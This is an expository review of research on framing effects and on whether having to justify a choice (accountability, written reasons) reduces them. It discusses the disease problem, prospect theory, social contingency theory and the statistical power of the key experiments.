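# Does Having to Justify a Decision Reduce Framing Effects?

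## Framing effects, accountability and how one changes the other

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same options in a different but equivalent way. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1980s, usually by giving one group a problem worded in terms of gains and another group the same problem worded in terms of losses, then comparing their choices. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment or choice to others. It may reduce framing effects, since people who have to give reasons may attend more to the options and less to the wording. But accountability can also leave a bias unchanged or make it worse, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the conditions for each outcome in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*.

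### The disease problem

Much of the research goes back to a problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

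| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose sure programme | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

All four programmes leave an expected 200 survivors out of 600. In the lives-saved version, the sure programme saves 200 people, and the gamble saves an average of 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200. In the lives-lost version, the sure programme results in 400 deaths, and the gamble results in an average of 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400.

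Both the sure programme and the gamble are reasonable choices, since people may dislike taking risks with lives or dislike writing off 400 people in advance. But no stable attitude to risk explains why the share choosing the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points when "saved" became "die". Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe such reversals as violating invariance, a criterion of rational choice which requires that preferences not depend on how the options are described. In the 1981 paper, the same reversal also appears among university faculty and physicians.

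A fifty-point gap is large by later standards. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. The gap was about 26 points in a later project that varied the subject matter, numbers and layout.

### How prospect theory explains the switch

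Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, a model of choice they had published two years earlier. In this model, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Going from $10 to $20 feels like a bigger improvement than going from $110 to $120, and the same is true of losses. The wording sets the reference point. "Saved" leads the reader to start from 600 deaths, so 200 survivors register as a gain, whereas "die" leads the reader to start from everyone being alive, so 400 deaths register as a loss. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is less appealing than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people tend to prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 deaths for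 certain.

In a 1992 version of prospect theory, which Kühberger reproduces, the value of a gain x is x raised to the power 0.88. That makes a sure gain of 200 worth about 106, against about 93 for the gamble. For losses, the same exponent gives about −195 for the sure option and −186 for the gamble, and the theory then multiplies both by 2.25 because losses hurt more than equal gains please. Since the multiplier applies to both options, it doesn't change which one is preferred. The switch in this problem therefore comes from the flattening of the value curve, not from "loss aversion", the popular explanation. The theory also has people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes a chance of saving everyone less attractive and a chance of losing everyone less unpleasant.

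According to fuzzy-trace theory, one of the rival explanations, people reduce the numbers to a gist. They then prefer "some saved" to "some saved or none saved", but prefer "some die or none die" to "some die". Kühberger doubts that framing effects have a single source.

### Risky-choice framing and attribute framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which a sure option and a gamble are described as gains in one version and as losses in the other. Attribute framing is simpler and describes one feature of one thing either positively or negatively. For example, ground beef can be described as 80% lean or 20% fat, and a diagnostic test as 95% accurate or as wrong 5% of the time. People then rate the thing or decide whether to accept it, and they tend to rate it higher when the description is positive.

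Prospect theory's account of risk does little to explain attribute framing, which involves no gamble. Most researchers instead suppose that a positive word calls up positive associations. The evidence is also thinner than for risky choice. Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis of attribute framing as a whole, only one on food, where the wording strongly affected attitudes but had almost no effect on what people intended to do. So a finding that written reasons weaken one kind of framing effect does not show that they weaken the other. A person can correct for the word "lean" with one subtraction, but correcting for "saved" requires noticing that the sure option also involves losses and then rethinking one's attitude to a risk.

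Political scientists also use "framing" to mean stressing different considerations. For example, one speaker might present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as government spending. Those descriptions are not equivalent, so people can react to them differently without being inconsistent.

### Are the two wordings really equivalent?

Some researchers doubt that even the disease problem passes this test. The lives-saved description of the sure programme mentions 200 people and leaves out what happens to the other 400. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the lives-saved version describes a better programme, and people who switch their choice between versions are behaving sensibly.

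*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports an experiment in which people said how they had understood the number. Of those who saw the usual wording, 64% took it to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Only the "at least" readers showed a framing effect. When the description covered everyone (200 saved and 400 not saved), most people read the numbers as exact and the effect disappeared.

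The obvious check is to add the word "exactly" to the problem. Simmons and Nelson (2013) did so in *Exactly*, repeating one of Mandel's experiments with about 98 people per condition, two and a half times as many as in the original. They still found a strong framing effect.

The best evidence on complete descriptions comes from DeKay (2026). In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, he gave 1,697 US adults four choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard incomplete wording, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% of the time in the loss version. When both versions spelled out the good and bad sides of every option, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap shrank from about 24 points to about 10. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions,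 but they were small. DeKay had 477 people in this comparison, against 97 in the experiment he was replicating.

Incomplete wording therefore seems to cause much of the standard framing effect, more than half of it in DeKay's data, but some of the effect remains when the wording is complete. This complicates the case for asking people to give reasons. If the request reduces framing effects in the standard problem, it may do so only by getting people to fill in the missing 400, which the description could have included.

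### What accountability includes

Researchers use the word "accountability" for several treatments that have little in common beyond some pressure to justify oneself. A systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments in 211 studies, on subjects including auditing, negotiation and job interviews. TheorizeIt's *Accountability theory* uses a definition from Vance, Lowry and Eggett that combines at least four things: a possible obligation to explain one's actions, another party to explain them to, the judgment that party may pass, and the consequences it may impose.

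A written-reasons requirement means that people must write down the rationale for a choice, whether or not anyone will question it. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) used a typical one in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. Half of their participants had to say which option they preferred and "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice", an instruction that did not mention any questioning.

Expecting to be questioned is different, because the decision-maker has to prepare for a listener who may object and may have their own opinions. Being identifiable is also different, since a signature on a form ties a decision to a person even if the form has no room for reasons. A person can also be responsible for the outcome without explaining anything, like a fund manager who will lose the job if the fund falls but is never asked about individual trades.

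Experiments can separate giving reasons from social pressure. In *An information processing view of framing effects*, Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) had all 320 participants write reasons for every choice, but removed most of the social pressure by telling them to assume that they would stay anonymous and had no personal involvement in the situations. An experimenter who asks for a name, a written rationale and an interview all at once may find that the combination works, but will not learn which part was responsible. This matters to an organisation because an interview takes up two people's time, while a text box costs almost nothing. More explanation also does not guarantee more thought. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats the detail of an account, the amount of deliberation and the severity of sanctions as things that can vary separately.

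The effect of accountability also depends on when a person learns of it. Accountability is pre-decisional if they learn of it before forming a view or making the choice, and post-decisional if they learn of it only afterwards. A manager who hears on Monday that the board will ask about Wednesday's decision can still decide differently, but one who hears on Thursday cannot, and may turn to bolstering, which means collecting arguments for a position already taken instead of examining it. Post-decisional accountability can still affect a later judgment or a willingness to reverse course. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in an interview with Government Executive (2017), said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people need to be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

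The last distinction is between process and outcome accountability. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, including what they looked at and which alternatives they weighed. Under outcome accountability, they have to answer for how it turned out. A doctor who followed a sound procedure but lost the patient would be judged well on process and badly on outcome. In the disease problem, process accountability would mean explaining why the gamble seemed better than the sure programme, and outcome accountability would mean answering for the deaths if the gamble failed. Having to answer for those deaths could easily make someone more cautious in both versions of the problem without reducing the effect of the wording.

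### What it takes to show that accountability changed a framing effect

Moderation is the statistical term for when the size of one effect depends on another factor. Here, the effect is framing and the factor is having to give reasons. Testing for moderation takes four groups, or cells, so that each wording is tried with and without having to give reasons. Suppose the following shares of each group choose the sure programme.

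| | Lives saved | Lives lost | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Reasons | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The moderation is the difference between the two framing effects, 40 − 20 = 20 points. In these invented data, having to give reasons halved the framing effect.

Jou and colleagues provide a real example, though with a factor other than accountability. Some of their participants read scenarios that explained why saving some people meant losing others (for instance, there was only enough medicine for 200), and the rest read scenarios without an explanation. Without the explanation, the share of sure choices was 64% in the gain version and 36% in the loss version. With it, the shares were 48% and 46%. The gap fell from 28 points to 2, so the moderation was 26 points.

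Detecting whether accountability changes a framing effect takes many more people than detecting the framing effect itself. If a cell has n people and a proportion p of them choose the sure option, the variance of that proportion is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The change in the framing effect is a difference of differences, which combines four independent proportions, so its variance is at most 4 × 1/(4n) = 1/n and its standard error is at most 1/√n. A true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). For a 20-point change, setting 2.8/√n = 0.20 gives n = 196 per cell, or 784 people in total. By the same reasoning, detecting the original 40-point framing effect with two cells takes about 25 people per cell.

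Those figures assume a framing effect of 40 points. If the effect is 22 points, the meta-analytic average, and giving reasons halves it, the moderation is 11 points and the experiment needs about 650 people per cell. With 50 per cell, researchers could reliably detect only a moderation of about 40 points, which would eliminate even a large framing effect. Having each person answer several problems helps somewhat, but less than getting the same number of answers from different people.

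A study that finds "no significant interaction" in a small sample has not shown that giving reasons has no effect. The opposite mistake is more tempting, which is to find a significant framing effect without reasons and no significant effect with them, and conclude that reasons removed it. The two effects have to be compared directly. Mandel's test of the word "exactly" shows why. In his data, as Simmons and Nelson report them, the framing gap was 32 points with the standard wording and 16 with "exactly". But there were only about 38 people per cell, and a difference of that size between the two gaps could easily have arisen by chance (p = .293).

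A shift in overall risk-taking can also be mistaken for moderation of the framing effect. Suppose that writing reasons makes people bolder, so that the share choosing the gamble rises from 30% to 45% in the lives-saved version and from 70% to 85% in the lives-lost version. The framing effect is still 40 points. (When a share gets close to 0% or 100%, a shift in risk-taking can change the framing effect too, because the share has no room left to move.) LeBoeuf and Shafir saw a slight shift of this sort in the disease problem, where 51% of those giving reasons chose the gamble against 46% of the others, averaged over both wordings. That average doesn't show whether the framing effect changed. There can also be a framing effect without the majority changing sides. In DeKay's standard problems, most people took the sure option under both wordings, but the share doing so differed by nearly 24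 points.

All of these comparisons are between subjects, meaning that each participant sees only one frame and the researcher compares groups. This measures how much the wording changes people's choices on average, but it cannot identify whose choices changed. Kühberger describes roughly three-quarters of the 1981 participants as showing the effect, but nobody in that experiment answered both versions. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 94% of people would have answered the two versions inconsistently, depending on how many would have switched in the unexpected direction.

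In a within-subjects design, each participant sees both frames, so researchers can see whether the same person answers inconsistently. But participants who recognise the second version as the same problem may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, even if the first wording swayed them as much as anyone else. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who enjoy hard thinking were more consistent across the two versions but no less affected by the one they saw first. Within-subjects experiments therefore test whether people can spot the equivalence when they see both descriptions. Someone approving a plan at work usually has only one description, so between-subjects results are the better guide to that situation.

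## What theory predicts about justification and bias

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on accountability, but very few involve framing. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review by Aleksovska and colleagues, covers research published between 1970 and 2016. The reviewers searched five databases for "accountability" and "experiment", screened 6,559 records and assessed 594 articles in full. Of the 211 studies they kept, only one has a title that mentions a frame, and it examines how well people judge whether two things vary together.

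The search terms partly explain this. An experimenter who asks for a "rationale" may never use the word "accountability", and LeBoeuf and Shafir's paper on written reasons is not on the list. A study of several decision errors may also include a framing problem without mentioning it in the title. Still, theorists developed their ideas about accountability mostly by studying other biases, such as overconfidence and clinging to first impressions. Anyone who wants a prediction about framing has to derive it from their theories, and the leading ones lead to different predictions.

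### The social contingency model

Tetlock's social contingency model assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the easiest response is to adopt a view the audience will accept. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they cannot do this, so they try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. If they have already committed to a position, backing down would make them look weak, so they look for reasons to support it, which is called bolstering.

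In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. One group was promised anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some of them believed this person was liberal, some believed the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and others afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing one side of an issue and 3 means seeing two sides without connecting them.

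| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written before opinion | Complexity, thoughts written after opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views are unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views led to the most complex thinking, but only among people who wrote before giving an opinion. Among those who wrote afterwards, accountability made thinking simpler. Both groups knew about the discussion from the start, so learning of accountability early was not enough, and people also had to think before committing themselves. A form that asks for a decision and then for the reasons is closer to the condition in which people wrote afterwards, even if they know the second question is coming.

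People also shifted their opinions towards those of an audience whose views they knew. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, the average was 5.49 for those expecting a liberal, 4.80 for those expecting nobody and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative. This shift occurred only when people had written down their thoughts first. It seems to have come from imagining how the other person saw the issue, rather than from the quick, unreflective habit described in the model. Committing to an opinion simplified people's thinking only when they also expected an audience, contrary to the prediction that private commitment would be enough.

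This is decent evidence that audience and commitment change how people reason, but it bears only indirectly on framing. None of the four issues has a correct answer, and the experiment measured the thoughts people wrote down, not whether they avoided a bias. Even the most self-critical group averaged about 2, below the score for plainly seeing two sides. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, which are more relevant, people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident in predicting how others would behave.

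Suppose a health official has to choose between the two programmes in the disease problem and knows that the minister dislikes gambles. The official will recommend the sure programme under either wording, so the framing effect disappears, even though the official has not noticed that the two wordings describe the same programmes. But if the official expects the minister to read the same description and react as most people do, the acceptable answer changes with the wording, and the framing effect stays the same or grows.

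The model gives the most reason to expect a smaller framing effect when the official does not know the minister's views. An official who recommends saving 200 people must be ready to say what happens to the other 400, and preparing that answer means thinking about the deaths that the lives-saved wording left out. Once the official has chosen, the framing effect on that choice cannot shrink, and the official will probably defend it with whatever reasons the wording offered.

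Consistency that comes from conformity may also be temporary. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's position and snap back once the audience is gone. Conformity can also affect which evidence people use. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

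### When accountability helps, does nothing or makes things worse

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock turned the model into a longer list of conditions. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion and the audience meets five requirements:

- Its views are unknown, because people otherwise tend to agree with it.
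- It cares about accuracy, because people otherwise work on making a good impression.
- It asks about the process and not just the outcome. Worry about an outcome that is partly down to luck can make thinking more rigid, and gives no guidance on how to decide.
- It is reasonably well informed, because a weak argument may satisfy an audience that knows little.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask. People who think an audience has no business influencing them may assert their views more strongly or stop making an effort.

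Few real audiences satisfy all five. Employees usually know their line manager's opinions, and an auditor may care more about whether a record exists than about whether its reasoning is sound.

Careful thinking does not always improve a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, therefore proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Their 1999 explanation was that the effect depends on where the bias comes from.

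Accountability should reduce a bias that comes from inattention, as long as people already know how to do better. Someone who judges a job applicant on the first two answers can correct that judgment by listening to the rest of the interview. Accountability should have no effect if the correction requires a rule that people have never learned. A person who doesn't know why small samples are unreliable will not discover the reason by looking at the same numbers for longer.

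Accountability should make a bias worse if the biased answer is the easiest to defend, or if the bias comes from trying to use too much information. For instance, an accountable person may give weight to irrelevant details because ignoring them would look careless. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list this kind of distraction among the harmful effects of accountability, along with greater aversion to risk and ambiguity. Among the benefits, they list better-calibrated probability estimates and more attention to evidence against one's own hypothesis.

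Framing could fall under any of these headings. If people are swayed by "200 people will be saved" because they never think about the remaining 400, more attention should reduce the effect. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts a reduction, since people who work through the numbers no longer rely on the gist. Prospect theory gives less reason to expect one, because a person can carefully compare 200 certain survivors with a one-in-three chance of saving 600 while still treating 600 deaths as the starting point. To avoid the framing effect, that person would have to think of redescribing the problem, which is closer to a technique that people have to learn. If "saved" makes the sure programme easier to defend and "die" makes the gamble easier to defend, accountability could even increase the effect.

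DeKay's complete descriptions shrank the framing effect by about 14 points, which gives a rough idea of how much extra attention could achieve. If having to justify a choice led everyone to fill in the missing information, and did nothing else, a similar drop would be a reasonable guess. Detecting it would take about (2.8/0.14)² = 400 people per cell. If only half of people filled in the information, the drop would be about 7 points, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per cell. So even if justification does reduce framing effects in this way, a small experiment could easily miss it.

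Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the laboratory evidence for process accountability carries over to organisations. In most of the experiments they review, people did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to find an approach that almost anyone would accept. Organisations usually tell employees which procedures are considered good, so employees can satisfy their superiors by following them, even if the procedures are poor. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar worry, that process accountability can turn into bureaucratic ritual, with analysts spending their effort convincing superiors of their rigour.

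Patil and colleagues also point out that experimenters may have treated people under process accountability with more respect. Experimenters usually interviewed these people about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests that someone valued their thinking, whereas people under outcome accountability sometimes got only a bonus for being right. Wording could also matter, since "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds friendlier than an instruction to defend one's views. Part of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from better treatment.

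These criticisms may explain why summaries of the field differ so much. Aleksovska and colleagues found many desirable effects of accountability on individual decisions, whereas Tetlock thinks most forms of accountability do not help. Both can be right if experimenters have mostly tested the forms that work best.

### Can people tell which answer is better?

Simonson and Nye (1992), in *The effect of accountability on susceptibility to decision errors*, argued that accountability reduces an error if people can tell which answer their evaluators will judge more rational, or if processing the information more thoroughly would reveal the better answer. If neither condition holds, people who want to look competent can't tell which answer would achieve that, however hard they try.

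The decision whether to continue a failing project can meet the first condition. A manager who has been told not to throw good money after bad can guess that an evaluator will disapprove of "we have already spent so much" as a reason to continue.

Someone who sees only the lives-saved version of the disease problem has no such clue, and both programmes are defensible. A framing effect is irrational because the answers to two descriptions of the same problem do not match, but this person gives only one answer. An evaluator who sees that answer cannot find the mistake either. The person may worry about seeming too cautious or too reckless, but these worries concern risk, and adjusting for them could move choices in the same direction under both wordings.

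The second condition holds only in part. The two programmes have the same expected number of survivors, so calculating it does not show which one to choose. Working out that 400 people will die gives people the other description, but nothing in the problem prompts them to do so. Those who do understand the choice better, but it still has no correct answer.

The alternative description is easier to find in attribute framing than in risky choice. A person preparing to defend the purchase of a diagnostic test described as 95% accurate might well work out the error rate, because a sceptic would obviously ask about it. Doing so may not remove the pleasant associations of "accurate". Simonson and Nye's conditions therefore suggest that having to justify a decision is more likely to reduce framing effects in attribute framing than in risky choice, provided that the audience seems likely to ask about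 the downside.

People who see both versions, however, can fairly easily tell that changing their answer will look irrational, so the first condition holds and accountability should make them more consistent. But they can be consistent just by repeating their first answer, so the improvement need not carry over to people who see only one frame.

### Reason-based choice

The theories so far don't explain where people get their reasons. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argued that people often decide by looking for reasons for and against each option and picking the one with the best support. They do this even when nobody has asked for an explanation, because they want to be able to justify the choice to themselves.

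One of their examples concerns a custody dispute. One parent is average in every respect. The other has a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also travels a lot for work and has a very active social life and minor health problems. When asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% of people chose the second parent. When another group was asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose the second parent. Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. This happens because people look for reasons in favour of a parent when asked about awarding custody and reasons against when asked about denying it, and the second parent offers more of both.

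The participants in this example probably had good reasons for their answers. If they had written them down, one group could have mentioned the close relationship and the other the travel, and the question would still have affected their answers. Similarly, in the disease problem, the word "saved" makes it seem wrong to gamble with 200 lives that are already safe, while the word "die" makes it seem wrong to give up on 400 people without trying. Both reasons sound respectable, so asking people to justify their choice may just lead them to write down the one suggested by the wording. If it also makes them rely more on reasons that are easy to state, the framing effect will grow.

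Another bias, the decoy effect, provides some support for this. People become more likely to choose an option when someone adds a similar but clearly worse one, since they can now say that their choice is better than another option. In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) found, in line with earlier studies, that having to answer to others does not reduce the effect and may increase it.

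But justification can sometimes help even when people choose based on reasons. A person who has to give three reasons may run out of the ones that the wording suggests, and then notice the 400 people it leaves out or calculate the expected results. Some reasons also apply under both wordings. "The expected number of survivors is the same, and I prefer certainty" supports the sure programme whether the description mentions lives saved or deaths. The effect of justification depends on whether people look for reasons beyond the first good one, and whether they do so while they are still willing to change their minds. They have much more motive to keep looking when an audience might ask an awkward question than when they are filling in a box on a form, where one plausible sentence is enough.

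The social contingency model therefore implies that justification is most likely to reduce framing effects in a person who sees only one frame when the audience's views are unknown. Simonson and Nye's conditions and reason-based choice give reasons to doubt that even this will work. The table applies these theories to the cases that experiments can separate.

| Audience | When people learn they must justify themselves | Frames seen | Predicted change in the framing effect |
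|---|---|---|---|
| Known to prefer one option under any wording | Before choosing | One | Smaller, through conformity |
| Expected to react to the same wording | Before choosing | One | None, or larger |
| Views unknown | Before choosing | One | Smaller if people look for what the description leaves out; none or larger if they rely on the reasons it supplies |
| None, written reasons only | Before choosing | One | Little or none; larger if people lean on the wording |
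| Any | Before choosing | Both | Smaller, though people may just repeat their first answer |
| Any | After choosing | One | None for that choice; later judgments may harden |
| Any | After the first answer, before the second frame | Both | Fewer reversals, because people defend the first answer; the first wording keeps its influence |

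## Experiments that ask people to write down their reasons

The simplest way to test these predictions is to have some people write down why they prefer an option and let others choose without comment. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s, mostly on students and often with the disease problem. Several reported that the framing effect shrank or disappeared when people gave reasons. But the most extensive early experiment found framing effects in all seven of its problems, and giving reasons did not significantly reduce any of them.

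### When everyone gives reasons

Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990) asked all their participants to justify their choices. LeBoeuf and Shafir, who reviewed both experiments, say that framing effects remained in each. So giving reasons does not always eliminate the effect. But because neither experiment had a group that chose without giving reasons, neither can show whether giving reasons reduced the effect.

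Reviewers disagree about what Fagley and Miller found. Takemura (2014), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, lists their experiment among those with no framing effect. *Framing Effects Dynamics and Task Domains* also describes it that way, and adds that the problem was about lives threatened by cancer. If they are right, the missing comparison group is just as much of a problem, because writing reasons may have removed the effect, or this problem may never have produced one.

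### Experiments that found a smaller effect

Miller and Fagley (1991) added a comparison group by asking only half of their participants to give a rationale. Each participant read one version of the disease problem and of several choices between monetary gambles. The wording significantly affected only those who gave no rationale, a result that later researchers often cite.

The results for individual problems are less convincing. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, two problems showed a framing effect only among people who gave no rationale, and one showed it only among people who did. That last result is odd if giving reasons reduces framing effects. Several other problems showed no effect in either group, so they can't be used to test whether reasons reduce it. Their lack of an effect is less surprising, because *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*,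 which covers 81 variants of the framing problem, notes that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention.

Takemura's 1994 experiment is much stronger evidence for a reduction. He randomly assigned 180 students to one of the two versions of the disease problem, and had half of each group write their reasons on a form before deciding. That left 45 people in each cell, who chose the sure programme at these rates:

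| | Lives saved | Lives lost | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 80.0% | 31.1% | 48.9 points |
| Written reasons | 46.7% | 62.2% | −15.6 points |

(The table in Takemura's book has the headings for the two conditions the wrong way round, but his text gives the figures as they appear here, and LeBoeuf and Shafir describe the result in the same way.)

The framing effect disappeared among those who wrote reasons, and even reversed slightly, although a reversal of that size could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups' framing effects is about 64 points (standard error about 14, 95% confidence interval about 37 to 92), so it is very unlikely to be chance alone. It is also suspiciously large. DeKay's complete descriptions reduced the framing effect by only about 14 points, less than half the low end of that interval. Either writing reasons did far more than get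 people to fill in the missing 400, or the experiment overestimated its effect.

Takemura's 1993 experiment is harder to count as a success. Among people who justified their choices, 54% took the gamble in the gain version and 81% in the loss version. Takemura did not consider this a framing effect, because most people preferred the gamble under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly disagree, because a framing effect does not require the majority preference to change. The 27-point difference is larger than the 22-point average in the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites. Writing down reasons may have reduced the effect, but it did not remove it.

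Sieck and Yates (1997) used a more demanding instruction. Before making a decision, people had to write a memo to themselves giving the best arguments for the option they planned to choose, compared with the alternatives, and answering the question "Why is that the smart thing to do?" Control groups decided without writing. *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*, Sieck's summary for a general audience, reports that the writers were reliably less biased than the control groups and more confident that they had chosen well. Sieck's explanation is that writing encourages people to explore other ways of framing the problem, which gives them a more complete picture.

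LeBoeuf and Shafir's account is more cautious. They say that in the disease problem, the reduction appeared only after participants had to spend 50 minutes with the problem before choosing. Even then, the share preferring the sure programme differed by 18 percentage points between the two versions, and Sieck and Yates did not report whether this difference was statistically reliable. Sieck and Yates also did not find a reduction consistently. The long wait makes it hard to say how much the writing itself contributed, because in 50 minutes participants could have thought the problem through, or become distracted and forgotten exactly how the options were worded.

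### Seven problems, with and without reasons

LeBoeuf and Shafir suspected that the earlier results differed partly because most researchers had used only one or two problems. They therefore gave 365 Princeton undergraduates a selection from seven problems, mixed with unrelated tasks in an hour-long questionnaire. Each student saw only one version of any problem and gave a brief rationale either for every choice or for none. The table combines the results for both groups.

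| Problem | What changed between versions | People | Result in each version | Smallest reduction reliably detectable, as a share of the framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Lives saved / lives lost | 234 | 28% / 68% chose the gamble | 85% |
| A sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | Outcomes seem like gains / losses | 333 | 28% / 57% chose the gamble | 100% |
| Buying a $20 theatre ticket | After losing a $20 bill / a $20 ticket | 230 | 83% / 63% would buy | 160% |
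| Voting for Carl or Frank | Carl / Frank represents the status quo | 363 | 57% / 39% voted for Carl | 160% |
| Surgery or radiation for cancer | Survival rates / death rates | 331 | 27% / 51% chose radiation | 125% |
| Fairness of a cut in real wages | Nominal raise / nominal cut | 360 | Average rating 2.79 / 2.35 on a 4-point scale | 115% |
| Tax allowance per child, poor compared with rich | Benefit for more children / surcharge for fewer | 173 | Average 0.45 / −0.90, where 1 favours the poor and −1 the rich | 35% |

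All seven framing effects were highly significant. Giving reasons significantly changed only one, making the effect in the surgery problem larger. In that problem, the wording had no significant effect on students who only chose, but a strong effect on those who also gave a rationale. The published test statistics imply a gap between wordings of roughly 11 points without reasons and 36 points with them.

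Reason-based choice predicts this result if people take their reasons from the wording. Someone who reads death rates can easily write "fewer people die during radiation", and may then rely on that reason more than they would have without writing it. But LeBoeuf and Shafir give the result little weight. They tested 28 interactions between the wording, the request for reasons and a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. With that many tests at the 5% level, we would expect one or two to be significant by chance.

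The instruction to write down reasons was strong enough to change some choices. In the election problem, 40% of those giving reasons voted for Carl, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But writing reasons did not clearly change how much people's preferences depended on the wording.

Some of the seven problems are weaker tests of whether thinking removes a framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the election and theatre problems are not pure framing problems, because their two versions differ in slightly more than the description. The election versions differ in which candidate represents the status quo, and the theatre versions differ in whether someone has lost money or a ticket. LeBoeuf and Shafir regard these differences as practically irrelevant to a rational choice, but someone who disagrees can answer the two versions differently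 after careful thought.

### How large a reduction could the experiment have missed?

The 234 people who answered the disease problem were split into cells of about 58. By the formula given earlier, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect was about 2.8/√58 = 0.37, or 37 points. Using the actual shares instead of the worst case lowers this to about 34 points. The framing effect was 40 points, so writing down reasons had to remove almost all of it for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If reasons had cut the effect in half, the chance of detecting the reduction would have been less than 40%.

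The last column of the table extends this calculation to the other problems. The standard error of the difference between the framing effects with and without reasons is twice that of the average framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir report an F statistic for each average effect, and the square root of F equals the effect divided by its standard error. The smallest reliably detectable reduction, as a share of the framing effect, is therefore 2 × 2.8/√F. For the disease problem, F was 44.0, which gives 5.6/6.63, or about 85%.

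A figure above 100% means that the experiment could not reliably detect even the complete disappearance of the effect. The figure was above 100% for the theatre, election, surgery and wage problems, so their non-significant results are, on their own, very weak evidence about whether writing down reasons reduces the framing effect.

The tax problem is far more informative. Its framing effect was so strong (F = 251.9) that a reduction of about 35% would probably have shown up, and none did. But the problem is about fairness and involves no gamble, so the result may not generalize well to risky choices.

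Analyzing the problems together makes it possible to detect smaller reductions in framing effects. If giving reasons reduces every framing effect by the same proportion, a combined analysis of the six problems other than tax could reliably detect a reduction of just under half. Adding the tax problem lowers the smallest detectable reduction to a little over a quarter. LeBoeuf and Shafir did not publish a combined test. They scored each student on how often their choices matched the direction of the wording, and the average was 0.63, where 0.50 would mean no influence. They compared these scores with how much the students enjoyed thinking, but not with whether they had given reasons.

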